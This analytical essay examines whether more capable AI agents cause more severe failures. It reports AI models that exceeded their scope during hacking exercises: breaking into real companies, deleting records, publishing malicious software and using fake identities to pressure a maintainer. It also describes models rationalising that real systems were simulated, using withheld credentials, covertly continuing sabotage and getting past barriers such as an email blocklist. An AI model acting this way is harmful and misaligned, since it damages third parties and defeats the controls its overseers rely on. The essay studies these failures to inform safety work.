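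All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the monitors and other safeguards the company has added since.

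The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The details in the table come mainly from the fuller analysis Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Model | Runs | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1, with over 1,570 actions | Gained administrator access to an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work; carried on until its token budget ran out |
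| Opus 4.7 | 4, with about 2,070 actions in the most aggressive | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Continued until the company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | 1, with about 1,330 actions | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files | Recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | 1, with about 1,880 actions | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |

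Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but still took it to be part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic judged in July, before it knew of the fourth incident, that this incident had the most serious impact.

Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic more, but luck limited the harm. PyPI, the public repository where the model published its software, removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of them leaked a credential, which the model used. If ordinary developers had installed the package, the same action could have done much more damage.

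The research model and the early Opus 4.6 both searched elsewhere after losing their intended targets. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable.

The incidents resemble a natural experiment, since four models had an unplanned internet connection and similar instructions. Severity didn't simply rise with capability. If it had, the early Opus 4.6 would have done the least harm, and Mythos 5 and the research model the most. Instead, Opus 4.7 deleted real records, while the research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped.

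This is weak evidence against the premise, and an upward trend would have been weak evidence too. The models had different tasks, met different outside systems, and had very different amounts of time to do harm. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions, with about 250 left. There were also only seven runs, and four of them hit the same company.

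Another problem is that Anthropic found the runs by searching for cases in which something had gone badly wrong. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That is reassuring about how often severe failures happen, but it leaves out the mild ones. If a model had made nine harmless blunders and one damaging one, only the damaging one would appear in the table, even though severity is the average over all ten.

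The incidents show how much persistence can achieve. Anthropic said in its July report that the models had used basic methods and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 met repeated obstacles and needed about 1,400 actions to publish its software. A model that gave up sooner, or lost track of its plan, would have published nothing. This fits the arithmetic of long chains, although nobody ran a weaker model through the same exercise to see where it would have stopped.

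### Several models on the same exercise

An incident at AISI allows a somewhat better comparison, because several models attempted the same exercise with the same access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs.

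| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the outcome in several cases depended on people being alert. Severity means expected harm, so a near miss counts towards it even if it does no damage.

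Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in 3 per cent. In the runs where this happened, both averaged about two such actions. By this count, Mythos 5 failed more often but did about as much each time. However, the count is crude because it treats a message to a stranger the same as a long campaign of deception, and the worst sequence of actions came from Mythos 5.

The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public messages and working accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, Sol probably came across this material. If so, part of what Sol did depended on Mythos 5's earlier activity. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs without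 this error.

### The incidents again, in simulation

To compare more models under similar conditions, Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor played the role of the model's environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

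A related set of scenarios gave the models ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. The percentages are shares of runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
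| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models don't necessarily behave worse, although the middle column might suggest so without its last three rows. The newest model, Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill and clearly beats Opus 5 on almost all of them, according to its system card. Yet it took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 5, so skill alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly.

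The figures measure how often a model crosses a line, and a run counts once whether the model invents one false name or breaks into ten companies. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how often severe failures happen than about how much damage they do.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, since the auditor was looking for harmful behaviour. In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was in some way fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The environment really was a simulation, so nobody can be sure that the same models would do the same to a real company.

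### Accidents in everyday work

Few companies will ask an agent to attack anything. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview mostly for research and programming, and the system card reports a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with those early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended all similar jobs on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public web page, though the user had not wanted it published.

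Neither accident needed a long chain of steps, so a much weaker agent could have caused the same damage. Most of the harm came from permission to end other people's jobs. A company could have prevented the accidents by withholding that permission, whichever model it used.

Other incidents depended more on skill. Early versions of the model found credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, for messaging services and stored source code, and edited files they had no permission to edit. So a test that gives two models the same permissions controls their access only at the start.

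Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions less often than earlier models, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic when it did. This is one reason the company called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and its riskiest. The finding is close to the claim that severity rises with capability, but the system card doesn't quantify the damage per incident for any model. Staff had also given Mythos Preview wider permissions than its predecessors and checked on it less often. Some of the extra damage probably came from the wider access, but the system card doesn't include enough information to tell how much.

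### How skill can also limit the damage

An agent that understands a system well enough to break it may also notice when it has broken something. It might then stop, undo the change or tell someone. These abilities make failures less severe, and they should also improve with capability.

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a failing agent does damage worth d dollars an hour, has a chance q in each hour of noticing and stopping, and can then repair a share r of the damage. It will run for 1/q hours on average, so

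severity = (d ÷ q) × (1 − r)

Faster damage needn't mean higher severity, as an example with invented figures shows. A weak agent that does $1,000 of damage an hour, has a 10 per cent chance of stopping each hour and repairs nothing will cost $10,000 on average. A stronger agent that does $5,000 an hour will cost $50,000 on average if it is no better at stopping or repairing. But if it has a 50 per cent chance of stopping each hour and can repair 40 per cent of the damage, it will cost $6,000 on average.

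The cyber ranges are good evidence that d rises with capability. It is much less clear whether q rises too. One apparent example is the research model, which recognised a real company and stopped without prompting. In July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic later restarted the research model many times from the point where it had stopped, and let it take up to ten further actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of these attempts. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of backing off, the model would continue for about 180 actions on average. If a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it could continue much longer. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

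Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was working on real systems, but it rarely did so during its run. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way only about 1 per cent of the time. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

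A reminder about the limits of the task had a strong effect that wore off quickly. When Anthropic inserted one just before Mythos 5 acted, the model stopped in 90 per cent of attempts. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40 per cent, though it understood computer systems just as well as before.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. When Anthropic then added a notice to the company's system saying that the model had no permission to be there, the share of attempts in which the model acted against the company fell from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

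Comparisons across models show no steady trend either. Anthropic put nine models into the three situations that had preceded the harmful actions and recorded how often each one held back on its next turn. In the situation where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the malicious package, Opus 5 held back every time and Mythos 5 about 23 per cent of the time. In the research model's run, the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time and Opus 5 almost never. Mythos 5.1 was the most consistent, holding back about 75 to 85 per cent of the time in all three situations. One turn is a short test, and in most cases the models were continuing another model's work, but the results suggest that stopping depends on the situation and on how Anthropic trained each model, as well as on capability.

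Some signs suggest that care and skill can improve together. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a test of destructive actions on live systems. Opus 4.5 failed 25 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 per cent and Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent. These rates don't show whether the remaining failures were more or less severe. Risky Bulletin, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes refrained from more extensive hacking even during its worst behaviour.

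A model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it was aware at the time that such actions were wrong. Before release, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In a later simulation, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5.

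There is less evidence about repair. A few of Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview, when it directed other agents, had caught wrong conclusions that would have caused problems with earlier models. It kept questioning the agents until it had good reason to trust the result. This is a real advantage of skill, but it prevents damage rather than repairing it.

The skill that helps an agent recover from its own errors can also keep a harmful run going. Mythos 5 worked around each failure for more than a thousand actions. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its target and could not repair it. It then tried to give up, but the command to do so failed, and it moved on to other people's machines. A more skilled model might have repaired the target and stayed within the exercise, or it might have done more harm to those machines.

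Some damage cannot be repaired by the time a model notices it. Anthropic stopped the Opus 4.7 run at various points and asked the model who had authorised it to enter a real company's system. Each time, it admitted that it had no permission. Once, it also listed the actions it should not have taken, including a command that had probably deleted a real person's account.

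## Why a barrier is less dependable against a model that can plan around it

Some damage is irreversible, so companies also put barriers around a model, such as an isolated network, a permission check or a monitor that can stop a run. The argument's third premise is that these barriers become less dependable as the model becomes more capable.

A model that can plan can search for the cases a barrier handles worst, so the barrier's failure rate depends partly on how good the model is at finding them. Seat belts don't have this problem because a crash doesn't adapt to the belt. A laboratory can measure how well a belt works in a given impact, and engineers can rely on the result for years.

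The closest parallel in car safety is that manufacturers design cars with the tests in mind. But they do this long before a crash, and the crash itself does not adapt to safety measures.

### Hazards that respond to the defence

Risk analysts argued over this difference after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government began to assess terrorism with methods first developed for nuclear reactor accidents. A common formula was

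risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this approach. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that analysts should not simply assign probabilities to what an intelligent opponent will do. They should work out the opponent's best response to each possible defence, and choose a defence with those responses in mind.

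Supporters of the formula replied that every probability depends on current knowledge, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011) answered with worked examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, the attacker waits until the chance of success is high enough, so the vulnerability figure depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. If a barrier works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and its operators switch it off for maintenance on the other, it fails 1 per cent of the time against an accident that happens on a random day, and every time against an attacker who knows the schedule.

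In another example, an attacker chooses between two ports. An attack would succeed 30 per cent of the time at port A and 60 per cent of the time at port B, and a successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack either to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each. If the attacker knows only these odds, B is the better target and the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would succeed, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending B alone then leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leaves 144,000. A model that explores its surroundings before it acts does the same kind of research as this attacker.

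A barrier's past record can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine elite and ordinary attackers who have tried two kinds of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen the defence against attack A, even though attack B works better for both groups. B looks harmless only because nearly everyone who tried it was an ordinary attacker. Similarly, a barrier's excellent record over thousands of runs by weaker models may be little guide to how well it would hold against a stronger one.

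The formula for expected harm (uses × failure rate × severity) can be misused in the same way. It is true by definition, but a failure rate or severity measured with one model behind one barrier may change when the model or the barrier changes.

Engineers usually treat accidents as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. A safety engineer can test a part many times and use its average failure rate, but a security engineer has to ask what the worst case is and whether an opponent could find it. Security engineers can also use deterrence, because an opponent who sees that an attack would fail may not try. In the ports example, an attacker who could research both targets in advance would attack only 72 per cent of the time. Greater capability therefore doesn't always make a barrier less dependable, because a model that correctly judges a barrier to be solid may give up on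 it sooner than a weaker model would.

### How search changes the failure rate

A simple calculation shows how much difference search can make. Suppose each way of getting past a barrier has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, and a model can try k of them. Then

chance of getting past = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

The last column of the table assumes three such barriers, one behind another, with k attempts at each.

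| Attempts at each barrier | Gets past one barrier | Gets past all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 | 63% | about 1 in 4 |

The barriers are equally well built in every row, and only the amount of searching differs. A more capable model can search more by thinking of more approaches or by working usefully for longer. It may also work out in advance which approaches are promising, so that it needs fewer attempts.

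The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the model can tackle the barriers one at a time and that failed attempts have no consequences. If it had to get past all three in the same attempt, with no sign of which one had stopped it, 100 attempts would give it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If each failed attempt had a 10 per cent chance of ending the run, the model would get past a single barrier only about 9 per cent of the time, however many times it was willing to try.

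Some barriers also have very few weaknesses for a model to find. A computer with no network connection is hard for any model to escape. Anthropic believes its four 2026 incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. A configuration error had already left that barrier open, so the models didn't have to defeat it.

### Layers with a shared weakness

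Engineers often put several barriers in a row so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in a million times. But there may also be a weakness that defeats all three at once. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for two barriers. Extended to three, it is

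joint failure = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

where c is the probability that the shared weakness defeats all the barriers, and each q is the probability that one barrier fails for reasons of its own. If c is 1 in 1,000 and each q is 1 in 100, the joint failure rate is 0.001001, about 1,000 times the rate for independent barriers. Making each barrier ten times as reliable would then achieve almost nothing, since nearly all the joint failures come from the shared weakness.

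In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten in the extreme case where they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions.

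Shared weaknesses can be hard to see. Sakharov's examples include a common sensor, power supply or maintenance procedure. The collider has several monitoring systems that detect faults in different ways, but they may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. In Anthropic's incidents, the configuration error probably weakened two layers at once. It opened the network, and because the prompts still described the network as closed, the models could more easily conclude that the systems they found were simulated.

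Testing can't easily settle whether barriers are independent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three barriers fail together at most once in a million trials, testers would need about three million trials without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software has to be extremely reliable.

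Where experiments are practical, they have contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

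Redundancy still helped. The average program failed 387 of the million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 on average. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

The same problem arises when one AI model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from 71 models and finds that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for models from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per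 cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often made the same mistake.

Greater capability could therefore weaken a set of layers even if the model never plans around them. A developer that upgrades a model and its monitor together may get two systems that miss the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software, where similar models may write, defend and test a program, and some flaws will escape all three. Anthropic found an example of a shared mistake when it tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor accepted the model's mistaken view that its surroundings were simulated. However, exam questions are only a rough stand-in for such failures, and a better monitor may make so many fewer mistakes that the overlap matters less.

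### Three kinds of failure

A barrier's reliability also depends on why the model fails. If the model fails at random, its mistakes are no more likely to hit the barrier's weak points than its strong ones. We can then use the barrier's average failure rate, much as we do with seat belts, and layering barriers works well as long as they share no weakness.

A model may instead try to get past a barrier only because it blocks the task. The more ways it can try, the more likely it is to find one that works. However, finishing the task gives it no reason to behave differently during a test or to get around barriers that aren't in its way.

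A model with a lasting hidden goal would be an opponent in Cox's sense. It could behave well during testing, wait until a barrier was down, and choose the attack its developers least expected. Good test results would then be weak evidence that the barriers would hold.

### Systematic and incoherent errors

Research on wrong answers offers some indirect evidence about which kind to expect from more capable models. In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue one goal, pointing out that humans are intelligent and yet "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They usually had a model attempt each question or task at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

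error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Errors caused by a hidden goal should be mostly bias, while random failures should be mostly variance.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that errors become more incoherent the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and programming. It also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They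 conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The paper also found that averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. Having a monitor check the same action five times can therefore correct its random errors, but not a mistake it makes every time.

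In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that incoherence is only a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance. If one model has 10 units of squared bias and 10 of variance, and a better model has 1 and 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent even though both kinds of error fall. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining systematic errors could do. RobertM adds that in most of the paper's experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

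In the comments, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only whether errors were consistent between attempts. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. One of them still defended the approach, arguing that trends in small models often continue in much larger ones, and that a deceptive model's errors would show a high share of bias. But another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy in a game. An attacker that varied its methods so a defender couldn't predict them could therefore score as incoherent.

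*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) questions the finding about long reasoning. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that better models make more similar mistakes. This doesn't contradict the findings of Hägele and colleagues, who compared repeated attempts by one model, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues compared different models. For barriers, the result about length is probably more useful, since it suggests that many failures on long tasks will vary from run to run. It is weak evidence against hidden goals, because most of the tasks gave a model nothing to gain by hiding one.

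### Persistence without a hidden goal

The 2026 incidents are more direct evidence, and they look more like a model pushing through obstacles than like either alternative. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't look random either, because it took severely harmful actions in most of the simulated runs.

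Mythos 5 got past one barrier by persisting. It needed an email address to publish its software on PyPI, which blocks some disposable email services. After other attempts failed, it found a service that PyPI had not blocked. A list that covers most such services will usually stop someone who tries one at random, but it works poorly against a model that keeps looking.

A model like this is still easier to contain than one with a hidden goal, because it isn't trying to mislead its testers. If it fails to get past a barrier in a test, that is real evidence that the barrier works. That evidence may not apply to a more capable successor, so testers have to repeat the tests for each stronger model. A crash laboratory doesn't have to repeat its tests each time a car gets a bigger engine.

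The evidence that these models had no hidden goals is weaker than the evidence that they were persistent. Anthropic assessed its own models and relied mainly on their written reasoning, which can omit things that influence them. It now thinks it trusted the models' statements about their beliefs too much in its first report. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

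Anthropic's analysis also leaves out the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. The model deceived an outsider to complete a task, which is different from deceiving its developer to protect a goal of its own. But a model with such a goal could use the same skills against the people overseeing it.

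## Whether fewer failures make up for worse ones

Failures can become more severe without AI becoming more harmful overall, provided that they also become rare enough. The harm to expect from each use of a model is the failure rate multiplied by severity. If severity rises by some factor, the failure rate has to fall by at least the same factor to compensate. If f₁ and s₁ are the failure rate and severity of an older model, and f₂ and s₂ those of its successor, the successor does no more harm per use when

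f₁ ÷ f₂ ≥ s₂ ÷ s₁

Suppose the older model fails once in 1,000 uses and each failure does 100 units of harm, or 0.1 units per use. Its successor fails only once in 5,000 uses, but each failure does 1,000 units of harm, or 0.2 units per use, which is twice as much. To do no more harm per use than the older model, it could fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. Most users would notice only that the newer model is more reliable, because few would ever see it fail.

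### Growth in use

Total harm also depends on how much people use the model. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of uses, total harm does not rise when

f₁ ÷ f₂ ≥ (s₂ ÷ s₁) × (n₂ ÷ n₁)

If people used the successor three times as much, it would have to fail no more than once in 30,000 uses. If severity and use both double every year, the failure rate has to fall by three quarters each year to keep total harm from rising. After five years, it must be less than a thousandth of what it was.

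Use of programming agents has grown at least that fast. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users of the company's own agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

If each use of a model brings the same benefit, harm per use is a fairer measure than total harm, just as deaths per mile is a fairer measure of road safety than total deaths. Total harm matters more when the damage is irreversible or falls on people who get none of the benefit.

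For real models, only the failure rate has been measured. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions, it fell roughly tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On that test, Mythos Preview does less harm per use if its average failure is less than about ten times as damaging as Opus 4.6's. If people use it twice as much, total harm falls only if its average failure is less than about five times as damaging.

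### A better-behaved model that carried more risk

Anthropic nevertheless judged that the greater severity of Mythos Preview's failures outweighed their lower rate. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned release on nearly every measure it had, meaning that it behaved most as its developers intended. The company also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

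To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. People hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to more remote and dangerous places, so the extra danger can outweigh the extra care.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the same applies to AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad aim. It often completes tasks in ways the average user finds less intuitive, so casual checks catch fewer problems. And because it works well with more autonomy and more powerful tools, people have an incentive to watch it less closely.

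The guide comparison fits the point about autonomy better than the point about harm. A guide's skill doesn't make a fall from a given ledge worse. The added danger comes from going to higher ledges, much as a powerful engine adds to injuries only through faster driving. But Anthropic also says that a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. A company could solve the problem of wider access by giving the new model only the old model's permissions, but that would not remove this difference in harm.

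The tests in which Mythos Preview failed less often measured a different kind of use from the one that led to its worst failures. Even its early versions looked less risky than Opus 4.6 in every assessment of how models tend to behave, yet those versions caused all the most severe incidents inside Anthropic. The company did not know how risky they were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests had difficulty reproducing the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

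Verma and Tkeshelashvili, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reject the climbing comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They object that it treats the risk as a matter of trust between a client and an expert, which makes software sound like a person and the danger sound voluntary, as it is for climbers who choose their mountain. They argue that people affected by AI are more like passengers on a commercial flight, with AI as the engine and partly the plane itself.

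The objection does not change the arithmetic, but it affects who can accept the result. A client who hires a better guide for a harder peak accepts the danger in return for the chance to reach the summit. When someone else's AI agent deletes a company's records, the benefits of wider use do not compensate the company, because it receives none of them.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili also point to evidence that failures did not become rarer in every situation. When AISI started Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage, the model carried on about twice as often as its predecessors, usually covertly, although it did not start sabotage unprompted in AISI's tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured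 failure rate will be too low.

Anthropic's risk ratings reflect this uncertainty. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its broader rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems.

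The new rating is therefore weak evidence that expected harm had risen. One of the incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which predates the April rating, so the rating changed partly because Anthropic had learned more about its models rather than because their behaviour had changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes a similar case, in which Anthropic's rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons worsened after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

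### How people respond to a more reliable system

People often take more risks with a safer system, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, traces the idea to a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes the offset in Peltzman's study as partial and cites research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

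US car occupants' risk of death per mile fell by about four fifths between 1960 and 2012, so any such offset in cars was far from complete.

People can respond to a more reliable AI by giving it more access or checking its work less. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and a user who approves every action catches 8 of them. A better model makes 5, but the user trusts it more, checks less and catches only half of them. The number of mistakes that get through rises from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000 tasks, even though the model makes half as many. If the mistakes are also more severe, the total harm rises further.

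Claude Code usage records show supervision changing in this direction. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the same study, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users.

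Experienced users may therefore be replacing one kind of supervision with another. An interruption can stop a long run of mistakes, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. The study is also weak evidence that reliability caused the change. It followed users as they gained experience, while the product was also improving, and Anthropic notes that some may simply have changed the default settings to suit their preferences.

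Developers can compensate too. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of training with human feedback, which makes models more reliable and may therefore make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The essay then works out how far this could go in a simple model of a single AI company, in which AI either causes a catastrophe or is safe. The company chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount of safety work S, and it maximises

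expected value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (C + k)

where a catastrophe has a value of zero and k is the value the company places on a world without AI. One formula for the chance of avoiding catastrophe that fits the essay's assumptions is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. The company's best choice is then C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The table sets k at 1.

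| Safety work | Chance of catastrophe with capability fixed at 1 | Capability the company chooses | Chance of catastrophe at that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 22% | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 59% |

Safety work steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe if the AI's capability is fixed, but raises it if the company can choose how capable an AI to build. With little safety work, the company does best to build nothing, and each later safety improvement leads it to build a more powerful AI. By the company's own standards, the extra value outweighs the extra risk, but other people face the same catastrophe and may value the benefits less.

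This extreme result depends on the assumption that more capability always brings more value. The essay contrasts motor racing, where slightly more speed can win a race, with air travel, where reckless flying would gain passengers very little. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be few crashes. Early safety improvements led to more flying and more crashes, but later ones greatly reduced crashes per flight.

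The essay takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. Developers competing to have the most capable model seem, like racing drivers, to have much to gain from taking more risk, while an office that uses an agent to tidy spreadsheets has little to gain.

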